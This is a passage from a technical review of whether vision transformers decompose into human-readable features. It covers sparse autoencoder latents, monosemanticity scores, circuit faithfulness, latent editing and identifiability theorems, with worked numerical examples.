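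$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, measured by a separate image model, normally DINOv2. $\tilde a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value in the image set is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is therefore an average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs where both images activate the unit strongly.

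For example, a set of four pictures might contain two of parrots, one of a ruler and one of a blank wall. The two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1. None of the three units below responds to the wall, so it contributes nothing to the sums.

| Unit | Activations (parrot, parrot, ruler) | Weights (parrot–parrot, first parrot–ruler, second parrot–ruler) | Score |
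|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.42 |

The researchers trained SAEs on the class token of a Large CLIP model, at four layers and at the final output. Each SAE had 1 to 64 times as many latents as the vector has coordinates (1,024 to 65,536 at the four layers), with about 20 active per image. The best neuron scored 0.01 at every layer, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Best scores in SigLIP and two other image models followed the same pattern. Even in an SAE with as many latents as there were neurons, about 90 per cent of the latents scored higher than the neurons, so the gain does not come only from having more units to choose from.

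The average latent scores far below the best one, though. The appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives average scores of 0.03 to 0.23, with the lowest at layer 11, the earliest layer tested. A perfect score can also be less impressive than it sounds, since a latent that fires on only two near-identical photographs would get one.

The neurons' score of 0.01 probably reflects how similar two random pictures are, regardless of which images activate the neurons most. A neuron usually has some activation on every image, so after rescaling it may sit near 0.5 on most of them. Suppose a neuron reaches 1 on ten parrots and stays at about 0.5 on 990 unrelated pictures. If parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and all other pairs have 0.01, the neuron scores about 0.01, because the 45 parrot pairs are outnumbered by nearly half a million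 others. A latent that fires on the same ten parrots and is zero elsewhere scores 0.9, even though the two units have the same top ten images. The published numbers suggest that something like this happened. The neurons averaged 0.0135 and hardly varied. When CLIP was used instead of DINOv2 to measure similarity, they all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the latents averaged 0.52 to 0.63.

In this comparison, "neuron" means one coordinate of the class token's vector, not a hidden unit in an MLP block. The residual stream mostly lacks a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be readable. The result therefore supports the claim that readable directions exist more strongly than the claim that MLP neurons are unreadable.

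The score agrees with people's judgements of similarity, especially when the two scores being compared are far apart. In one study, 71 online workers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, drawn from a mix of latents and original neurons, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority of three answers matched the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 100 per cent when the two scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6 per cent, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

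### From corners to foreheads

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports blind ratings that favoured latents over neurons. These ratings avoid the problem with the neurons' scores because raters look only at a unit's strongest examples. The researchers trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream of a label-trained ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept only SAEs that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. They labelled 200 latents in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's labels.

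The latents progress roughly from colours, lines and textures in early layers to object parts in later layers and whole objects in the last ones. One latent in the first layer of the label-trained ViT responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner fits inside a single patch. By layer 5 (counting from 0), a latent responds to animal foreheads, even across species that look quite different. Showing the raters individual patches helped, because many early latents seem meaningless if one looks only at whole images.

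The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their latents represented the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which people could recognise only with effort. This is some evidence against the claim that each feature matches a human concept, but not against the claim that each has a single meaning.

Two families of latents, curve detectors and position detectors, are easier to check because the researchers could measure what they respond to instead of judging pictures. Each curve detector in the label-trained ViT's second layer responds most to curves at one angle, and together the detectors cover the full circle. Position detectors respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the picture shows. Together they cover the whole image, and they become blurrier in deeper layers. We would expect both families if training had divided a job among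 separate features. Convolutional networks also have curve detectors, and language models also have position detectors.

### The residual replacement model

Readable latents might still play little part in the network's decisions. To test this, the researchers built a residual replacement model, a graph whose nodes are the latents in every layer, plus one node per layer for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Links run from each layer to the next. The importance of a link from latent $u$ to latent $d$ for an output $m$, such as the score for "Granny Smith", is approximately

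$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the output, then the importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The procedure picks the most important latents in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the strongest links to them, and so on back to the start. The result is a circuit, a small part of the graph that should account for most of the output.

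In the circuit for one picture of a Granny Smith apple, the latents in layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to green. Latents for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. A latent that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists through the remaining layers. Another circuit combines colour contrasts into line detectors, and line detectors into a curve detector. Researchers had already found the same sequence in a convolutional network.

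Faithfulness measures how much of the output a circuit preserves when everything outside it stays at its median value. If the class score is 2 with every node at its median, 12 with the full graph and 10 with the circuit, faithfulness is (10 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 80 per cent. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

| Units in the circuit | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
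|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

A few latents thus preserve most of the class score, far more than the same number of neurons. Some of that advantage comes from how an SAE works. On any one image, most latents are at or near zero, which is usually also their median, so fixing them at the median barely changes them. Nearly every neuron is active, so fixing it removes information. The gap between selected and random latents is therefore better evidence than the gap between latents and neurons.

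The researchers also removed selected latents in one layer and measured how much the activation of those selected in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54 per cent in all three models, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. The selected latents do seem to influence those in later layers, though the drop for random circuits is large enough that many latents must affect many others.

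The word "replacement" is slightly too strong. The graph skips the attention and MLP blocks and accounts for them only through gradients, as the researchers acknowledge. It also averages each latent over all the patches, which loses information about where things are. A faithful circuit identifies which latents matter for an answer, but it does not explain how attention or an MLP computes one latent from another. Some circuits, including one for a latent that represents the left side of an object, also contain the node for unexplained error, so part of their computation has no readable description.

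### Fish anatomy without part labels

Raters can usually find some theme in a set of pictures, so comparison with labels made beforehand is a stricter test. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison using fish anatomy. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on final-layer patch tokens that a Large DINOv3 model produced from about 56,000 fish photographs. Another 4,600 photographs came with outlines of ten body parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. Neither DINOv3 nor the SAE was trained on these outlines.

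The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each vector several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. This pushes general features into the early latents and more specific ones into the later ones.

For each body part, the researchers used labelled patches to choose the one latent that best predicted it. They scored the match by average precision, which equals 1 if every patch showing the part activates the latent more strongly than every patch that doesn't. The mean over the ten parts was 0.61, and nine parts scored at least 0.3. Of the 16 patches that most strongly activated each chosen latent, 93 per cent showed the right part. The latents matched common parts better than rare ones, which makes them less useful for discovering unusual anatomy.

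A comparison with other methods suggests that chance explains little of this result, even though choosing the best of 16,384 latents makes a lucky match more likely. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 labelled classes, Stevens and colleagues also chose the best of 16,384 k-means clusters for each class. The clusters' mean average precision was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.09 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. The best cluster for a class was about as pure as the best latent, at 80 and 81 per cent, but it covered only a small share of the class's patches, much less than the latent did.

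Even so, only 45 per cent of the 150 classes had a latent with an average precision of 0.3 or more. Fish photographs resemble one another far more than everyday scenes do, so body parts may be an unusually easy case. Finding ten latents for ten known parts also does not show what the other 16,000 or so respond to.

### Editing a latent

A latent that matches dorsal fins perfectly might still have no effect on anything the model does. Stevens and colleagues, in the earlier of their two papers, tested for effects by changing one latent and running the rest of the network. An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never exact, so they kept the error $x - \hat{x}$ and added it back after the edit. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and its activation changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the edited vector is

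$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,w_i .$$

Everything else in the vector stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the SAE's errors can't have caused any change in the output.

Their first example uses a Base CLIP model with an SAE of 24,576 latents at layer 11. In a picture of a blue jay, the wing patches strongly activated a latent whose other top examples were also blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed that latent, a bird classifier's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In the second example, they suppressed a sand latent in DINOv2. A segmentation classifier's labels for the "sand" patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed.

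These are selected examples, with no count of how often an edit has the effect expected from its label. The stability of the other patches may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because if the edit set the sand latent to zero, any patch where the latent was already zero entered the final layer unchanged.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports rates for 100 latents. The researchers edited CLIP's patch tokens inside LLaVA, a language model that takes images through CLIP, and another language model judged LLaVA's answers. They compared the latents' directions with those from difference in means, a simpler method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it.

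| Test | SAE latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Suppressed concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content survived | 81.4% | 38.7% |

The SAE was no better at inserting or removing a concept, but it did much less damage to everything else. One would expect this if its latents separate concepts that the simpler directions mix together. However, a latent's effects don't always match its top images. A golden retriever latent could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and some latents with clear top images had no evident effect.

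### Describing a latent from a blank image

Most labels for latents are based on the images that activate them most, so they can be misleading. A latent for branches may have birds in all its top images, because people often photograph branches with birds on them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this problem by not using such images. They give a vision-language model a plain white picture, add one latent's direction to every patch inside the image network, and prompt the language model to describe the picture. Their main tests used SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on a middle layer of the image networks in Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

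To test a description, Ferrando and colleagues used an image generator to make a picture from it and measured how often that picture activated the latent more than a random photograph. Chance is 50 per cent. For Gemma 3, descriptions from the blank image reached 67.5 per cent. Descriptions from the top images, with a heatmap showing where the latent was active, reached 79.1 per cent, and combining the two methods gave 83.8 per cent. Random directions of the same length did substantially worse than real latents, so the descriptions depend on the particular direction and are not just what a language model would invent for any distorted white picture.

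The blank image removed the bias it was meant to remove. The researchers examined the 300 latents in each model on which the two methods' scores differed most. For InternVL3, descriptions based on heatmaps mislabeled a background feature as an animal in 125 of them. Steering on a blank image never produced this error, and hiding all the inactive patches in the top images reduced the number to 19. These latents were selected for their large score differences, so the rate among ordinary latents is presumably lower. Still, because descriptions based on top images can mistake branches for a bird, some of the labels in other studies are probably wrong in the same way.

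### Influence without a unit of the model's own

A successful edit proves that moving along a direction affects the output, but many other directions would have had the same effect, so the edit does not prove that the direction is one of the units the model uses.

In a toy example, a classifier's own units are "blue" at (1, 0) and "feathers" at (0, 1). Its score for blue jay is the sum of the two coordinates, and its score for nutcracker is fixed at 1.5. A picture of a jay gives the vector (1, 1), so blue jay scores higher, 2 to 1.5. Removing the vector's component along each of three directions has the following effects.

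| Direction removed | Vector left over | Score for jay |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| "Blue feathers": (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| An arbitrary mixture: (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.04 |

All three edits change the answer to nutcracker, but only the first removes one of the classifier's units. The second is the most persuasive to a human observer because it fits the label "blue feathers" and has the largest effect. In general, if a later layer uses the vector's component along a direction $g$, an edit along $w$ changes that component in proportion to $w \cdot g$, which is nonzero for almost every $w$.

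Controls can rule out some explanations of an edit's effect. Comparisons with random directions rule out the possibility that any edit of the same size would have the same effect. In LLaVA, unrelated content survives the edit, which rules out many coarse mixtures. Neither result would distinguish a true unit from a slightly different direction, a combination of two units that usually occur together, or one piece of a broader unit that the SAE has split. SAEs trained on random data or random networks provide another baseline, and different measures of quality can rank the same SAEs differently. Evidence that latents belong to the model therefore has to include more than edits.

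### Local and global latents in CLIP

Outlier tokens hold information about the whole image, so the patches where a latent fires may not show what the latent means. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how many of CLIP's latents are affected. They took two crops of the same picture, the second shifted one patch down and to the right. Where the crops overlap, the patches contain identical pixels, and only their surroundings and their positions in the crop differ. A latent that responds to a dog's ear should fire on the ear in both crops.

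A latent's contextual dependency score measures how far its activation moves between two overlapping crops of an image. The score is the smallest average distance the activation in the first crop would have to shift to match the pattern in the second, divided by the diagonal of the overlap and averaged over the five images that activate the latent most strongly. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the overlap is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If a latent's activation sits on a single patch and moves three patches across and four down, it has moved 5 patches, which gives a score of 0.27. Ro and colleagues counted any latent scoring above 0.14 in this model as global.

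Most latents were local, but 29 per cent were global in CLIP ViT-B/16, 15 per cent in ViT-L/14 and 32 per cent in a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The global latents responded mostly to the outlier tokens. In ViT-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other tokens, while the local latents were three times as active on other tokens as on outliers.

This supports the view, because it suggests that an SAE can partly separate whole-image information from local information. Removing each group also has different effects. When Ro and colleagues subtracted the local latents from ViT-B/16's patch tokens and trained new classifiers on what remained, segmentation accuracy fell from 25.9 to 11.7. When they subtracted the global latents instead, it was 26.0, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.5 per cent. The local group is more than twice as large,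 so one would expect removing it to do more harm anyway. In the larger-image version of ViT-L/14, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy, so the two groups don't have the same roles in every model.

The global latents are a problem for the stronger claim that the recovered features are readable. In the examples Ro and colleagues show, the top images for global latents have less in common than those for local latents, and the heatmaps are diffuse. Some global latents still have a recognisable theme. For the others, a heatmap over the sky is better evidence of where CLIP had room to store information than of what it stored there.

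### How many features are active at once

Superposition works well only if few features are active at a time, and images may not meet that condition as easily as text does. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained SAEs on every layer of Base CLIP and DINO models. In CLIP ViT-B/32, they needed roughly 500 or more active latents per patch to explain about as much of the variance as language-model SAEs do. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors also have 768 dimensions, the figure is 12 to 74 per token. With 64 or 128 active latents, CLIP's latents were still visibly polysemantic. Having 500 active directions in a 768-dimensional space is far from the sparse case in which overlapping features barely interfere.

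Joseph and colleagues suggest several explanations. Each patch may have more to represent, because CLIP ViT-B/32 has only about 50 patches for a whole picture, while GPT-2 can spread a text over 1,024 tokens. Training methods designed for text may also be a poor fit for images. In either case, the features could be there, but current tools may fail to describe them compactly.

Studies with fewer active latents get worse reconstructions. For CLIP's class token, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that SAEs with about 20 active latents recovered between 64 and 79 per cent of the variance. In one of these setups, allowing a single active latent gave the most monosemantic latents overall but recovered only 31 per cent. The Matryoshka SAE that best matched ADE20K's classes had between six and seven active latents per patch and recovered about 30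 per cent of the variance, less than k-means did. The latents that people find easiest to read therefore don't give the most complete description of the activations.

The information an SAE leaves out is sometimes unimportant. In some layers of CLIP and DINO, Joseph and colleagues found that replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss, perhaps because the reconstruction filters out noise. They found this with only some types of SAE and do not yet know why.

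## The view that ordinary training gives no human-readable decomposition in general

Researchers who hold this view accept that vision transformers contain some readable heads and latents, but they doubt that these are typical. A training loss depends only on a network's outputs, and many internal arrangements give the same outputs. Unless something in training favours an arrangement whose parts match human concepts, the readable parts may be exceptions that people happen to notice.

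### Images alone do not determine their factors

Suppose the objects in a set of pictures differ only in size, $z_1$, and brightness, $z_2$. The two vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The new variables also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and they are jointly normal, so they are independent too. Both pairs give the same round cloud in a scatter plot. But an object of average brightness that is one unit larger than average is (1, 0) in the original variables and (0.71, 0.71) in the new ones, so changing only the size changes both new variables.

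Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell whether they were made by varying size and brightness or by varying $u_1$ and $u_2$. A network with one coordinate for size and one for brightness is disentangled under the first description, meaning that each factor changes only one coordinate. Under the second, $u_1$ and $u_2$ each change both coordinates, so the same network is completely mixed.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. The factors don't have to be normal. The proof transforms each factor separately into a normal variable, rotates the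 result, and transforms it back:

$$f(z) = T^{-1}\big(A\,T(z)\big),$$

where $T$ is the transformation and $A$ the rotation. No method can therefore learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images in general. It needs helpful assumptions, and the data have to satisfy them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 small image models using methods designed to separate the factors that vary between images. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they report that the choice of training objective explained only 37 per cent of the variance between models. Settings and random seeds seemed to matter more, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels. If methods built for this purpose are so unreliable, we shouldn't expect a ViT trained to name objects to separate these factors as a side effect.

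However, the theorem applies only to training on single images with no other information, while a ViT also gets a label, a caption or a second view of the same picture. Locatello and colleagues also say that disentanglement may be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

### What labels and paired views add

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, studied networks that learn to give similar vectors to two views of one image and different vectors to other images. In their model, an unknown process $g$ turns factors $z$ into an image, and the network $f$ turns the image into a vector, so the combined map is $h(z) = f(g(z))$. They assume that:

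- different factors never produce the same image;
- the factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere;
- the second view's factors $\tilde z$ cluster around the first view's, with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$;
- the network has as many output dimensions as there are factors, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited supply of other images.

At that lowest loss, the network's similarities match the true ones for every pair, up to a constant:

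$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) \propto z^\top \tilde z .$$

A map that preserves dot products in this way can only rotate, reflect and rescale. Training therefore undoes any nonlinear scrambling in $g$, which is far more than the impossibility theorem suggests. But the 45-degree rotation remains, because a network that stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead of size and brightness has the same loss.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a stronger result for factors that fill a box. If the loss uses the same non-Euclidean distance that governs the real pairs, the network recovers each factor separately, though not their order, sign or scale. One such distance adds up the absolute differences along each axis. By that measure, a step of (1, 0) has length 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.41. A network that rotated the factors would predict less accurately which views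 belong together, so its loss would be higher. With Euclidean distance, the step has length 1 either way, so the loss doesn't penalise the rotation.

In their simulations with ten factors, using Euclidean distance and no bounds on the network's outputs, a linear regression on the outputs explained 99.6 per cent of the variance in the factors. But the average correlation between a single factor and its matching output was only 0.58, compared with 0.47 for the raw observations. This correlation was about 0.99 when all the assumptions of the stronger result held. CLIP compares vectors by cosine similarity, which also does not change when both vectors are rotated, but the theorem does not cover CLIP's pairs of images and captions.

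Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for training on labels. They assume that each class $c$ has a central direction $v_c$ on the sphere, and that the factors of its images cluster around that direction with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}$. If classes $a$ and $c$ are equally common, the log-odds that an image belongs to $c$ rather than $a$ are $\kappa (v_c - v_a)^\top z$. A classifier with weights $w_c$ and scale $\beta$ computes these log-odds from the network's vector $f(x)$, and at the lowest possible loss the two agree:

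$$\beta\,(w_c - w_a)^\top f(x) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_a)^\top z .$$

If the classes point in enough different directions, these equations imply that $f(x)$ is a linear function of $z$. The network therefore recovers the factors up to a linear map, which can rotate, stretch and skew them.

In simulations, this worked almost perfectly for five factors, explaining 99.8 per cent of the variance, but less well for 20, explaining 82.1 per cent. Reizinger and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Linear classifiers on its second-to-last layer did better than chance at predicting most of a set of human annotations. This supports only the first of the four claims about decomposition, that a probe can read the information.

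Linear recovery also supports the second claim, that the vector is a sum of parts, because each factor has its own direction. But it doesn't identify those directions among the infinitely many others that would also give a valid sum. *DSReg* (2026) concludes that in every known case, singling out the individual factors requires structure from outside the representation objective. The theorems also don't show that the factors are human concepts, since they could be any variables that meet the assumptions, including ones people have no words for.

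### Sparsity as the missing assumption

Sparsity could supply the extra structure. If most pictures vary in size or in brightness but not in both, the scatter plot is a cross instead of a round cloud, and a 45-degree rotation becomes visible. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training recovers the factors up to a linear map, and that sparse coding then finds the individual directions. As evidence for the first step, it shows that ViT-B/16's vector for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for the elephant alone and the ball alone. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat.

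The second step works only if few factors are active at once. To recover $N$ factors from $M$ dimensions when at most $K$ are active, one needs roughly

$$M > C\,K \log(N/K)$$

for some constant $C$. Take 32,000 factors and ViT-Base's 768 dimensions. Ignoring the constant, eight active factors need about 66 dimensions, but 500 need about 2,080. Joseph and colleagues needed roughly 500 active latents per patch to describe CLIP well, so CLIP's patch tokens may not meet the condition. Even where the condition holds, Klindt and colleagues note that a standard sparse autoencoder can fail to find the right code.

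In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out when the first step fails. The answer depends on $n'$, the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels. If the representation has at least $n'$ dimensions, the part that the classifier reads is linear in the factors, and training leaves any other part unconstrained. If it has fewer, the best possible network is generally nonlinear in the factors. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $n'$ can be as high as 999, which is more than ViT-Base's 768 dimensions but less than ViT-Large's 1,024. The true value could be much lower, so we don't know whether ViT-Base has enough dimensions.

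Zhou and Klindt also prove that each neuron can encode exactly one factor, as in the first view. This requires sparse, non-negative factors, exactly as many neurons as factors, activations that are never negative, and a bias toward small activations. A ViT's class token has negative coordinates, so the result does not apply to it. The theorems therefore support the second view better than the first, because they show that ordinary training can give each factor a direction, but that finding this direction requires a further assumption.

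*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that the intermediate layers of supervised classifiers are nearly the same across training runs, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, can then reduce the difference to the order and sign of the coordinates. This would make a decomposition reproducible, but its parts could still fail to match anything in the world or mean anything to people.

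### The same picture from disordered parts

These theorems all assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that real training can produce networks with excellent outputs but badly organised internal representations. They call such a representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another.

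Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel shows everything that neuron does. This is impossible for a ViT because nobody can show it every photograph.

One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to develop further. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two outputs looked almost identical. In the Picbreeder network, many neurons showed orderly, symmetrical patterns, and changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye without disturbing the rest of the picture. In the trained network, the neurons mostly lacked the skull's symmetry, and changing a weight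 tended to distort several parts of the face at once.

The experiment proves that networks of any size can produce the same outputs with different internals, so a ViT's accuracy is not evidence that its representation is orderly. That large models are fractured and entangled is still a hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt that the skull example generalizes to ViTs.

The network was trained on only one skull, with its mouth in one position, so nothing in its training rewarded treating the mouth as a unit. A ViT is trained on images of open and shut mouths, on many faces and from many angles, so it can lower its loss by reusing one mouth detector. If this is right, fracture is most likely for concepts that appear in few contexts during training.

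Over many generations, Picbreeder visitors chose the pictures they found interesting, which may have favoured networks in which small changes had meaningful effects. The comparison is therefore between gradient descent on one image and a long search guided by people, and most ViT training includes nothing like that search.

Finally, a network with clean features along directions that cut across its neurons would also seem disordered if researchers only looked at single neurons and changed single weights. Researchers who have looked for such directions in ViTs have found some order. Editing an SAE latent in LLaVA left most unrelated content intact, which would be hard to achieve if everything were entangled. But this doesn't rule out fracture, since a latent for water at the beach may be one of several unconnected representations of water. A better test would check whether editing a concept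 in one setting also changes how the model handles it in others.

### Concepts as regions in DINOv2

The remaining argument is that some features, such as an object's orientation, may need more than a single direction. Angles of 1 and 359 degrees are almost the same, but a single scale from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends. A network can avoid this problem by storing the angle as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, but this takes two dimensions. Reizinger et al. and Klindt et al. both say that their linear theories don't properly cover pose.

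Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for departures from the one-direction picture in a Base DINOv2 model. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents, eight of them active per token, that explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. Many of the latents were readable. The 50 most important for segmentation all fired along the edges of objects, and those for estimating depth responded to converging lines, shadows or changes in texture. Other latents, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, fired only when a certain object was in the picture, and then everywhere except on that object.

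The edge latents also seem to show fracture, with one concept split into separate latents for animal ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins. But their directions lie close together in a low-dimensional part of the space, so these latents are at least related.

If DINOv2 arranged its features to minimise interference, the latents' directions would all be nearly at right angles. Most pairs were, but more pairs overlapped strongly than in random or optimally spaced sets of directions. Some pairs of latents pointed in almost opposite directions and represented the two ends of one scale. A few latents for position were active very often, though weakly, so they were not sparse. Within a single image, the patch vectors varied smoothly between a few extremes, even after Fel and colleagues removed the information about position.

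Some of the overlap may come from the SAE. To make its results more stable, Fel and colleagues required every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. These averages share whatever the activations have in common, so we would expect some overlap from this constraint alone. The smoothness of the patch vectors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the SAE.

Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of points from a few regions, each with landmarks at its corners. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding regions together. A rabbit's token might combine a point from a region whose corners are kinds of animal, a point from a region for position and a point from a region for depth. With $a_j$ for the landmarks, $T_i$ for the landmarks of region $i$, and $S$ for the few regions in use,

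$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\, \sum_{j \in T_i} \alpha_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in T_i} \alpha_{ij} = 1 .$$

If "rabbit" is a corner of a region, rather than a direction a token can move along without limit, then a token can become no more rabbit-like than the corner. Pushing it further produces a vector unlike any the model normally computes. This could explain why steering a model along an SAE direction often stops working, or backfires, when the steering is too strong.

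Attention provides a possible mechanism. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, so it lies in the region between them. Adding the heads' outputs gives a sum of points from several regions. But the vectors that a head averages change from image to image, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee a fixed region with "rabbit" at one corner.

The direct evidence is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues say. About ten landmarks per image reconstructed its tokens at least as well as the SAE did, although fitting landmarks to one image is easier than finding a single dictionary for all images. They also found that a straight line between two tokens left the area where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed inside it. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so any straight line between two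 of its points should stay inside. The result makes more sense if different tokens use different regions, which the hypothesis allows because only a few regions contribute to each token.

Regions also have the ambiguity of the size and brightness example. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. If a layer's activations filled a hexagon, we could not tell from its shape whether the network was combining three scales with two ends each or two sets of three landmarks. Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They suggest resolving it with attention weights and the outputs of individual heads, which would mean going back to the components that the first view starts from.

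### Overlap and interference

Overlap between directions may matter less than it seems. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that two features can interfere only when both are active. They define the effective interference between latents $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often they are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. Suppose two latents have an overlap of 0.5 but fire together on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and two others have an overlap of only 0.05 but fire together on 40 per cent. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 for both pairs, the effective interference is 0.0005 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, which is 40 times as much.

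Costa and Tolooshams tested this on SAEs for a small language model and for handwritten digits, not for ViTs. SAEs with tightly constrained encoders mainly reduced the overlap among latents that fired together, while more flexible SAEs left more of that overlap and compensated in other ways. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found only a weak relation between how similar two latents' directions are and how often they fire together. Much of the overlap they measured may therefore have little effect on any particular token. Checking this would require calculating effective interference for DINOv2.

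This evidence counts against a strict linear form of decomposition, in which every concept is a single direction, nearly at right angles to the others and with no upper limit, but it doesn't refute decomposition itself. A circle for orientation or a triangle for kinds of animal is still a part with its own meaning, and the token is still a sum of such parts. Costa and Tolooshams keep the additive form too. Researchers may need to look for groups of latents instead of single ones. An SAE could cover the circle with a dozen readable latents, each for a narrow range of angles, without showing that they all belong to one feature.

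A more serious problem for decomposition would be information that a sum of concept vectors can't represent. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle beside a red square. If the network adds up its vectors for blue, triangle, red and square, the total is the same as for a red triangle beside a blue square. Patch tokens can avoid this by storing each shape with its colour in a different place. The class token has only one vector for the whole picture, so it needs features for combinations, such as "blue triangle", or some other way of recording which colour goes with which shape, to tell the two scenes apart.

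## Why single neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things

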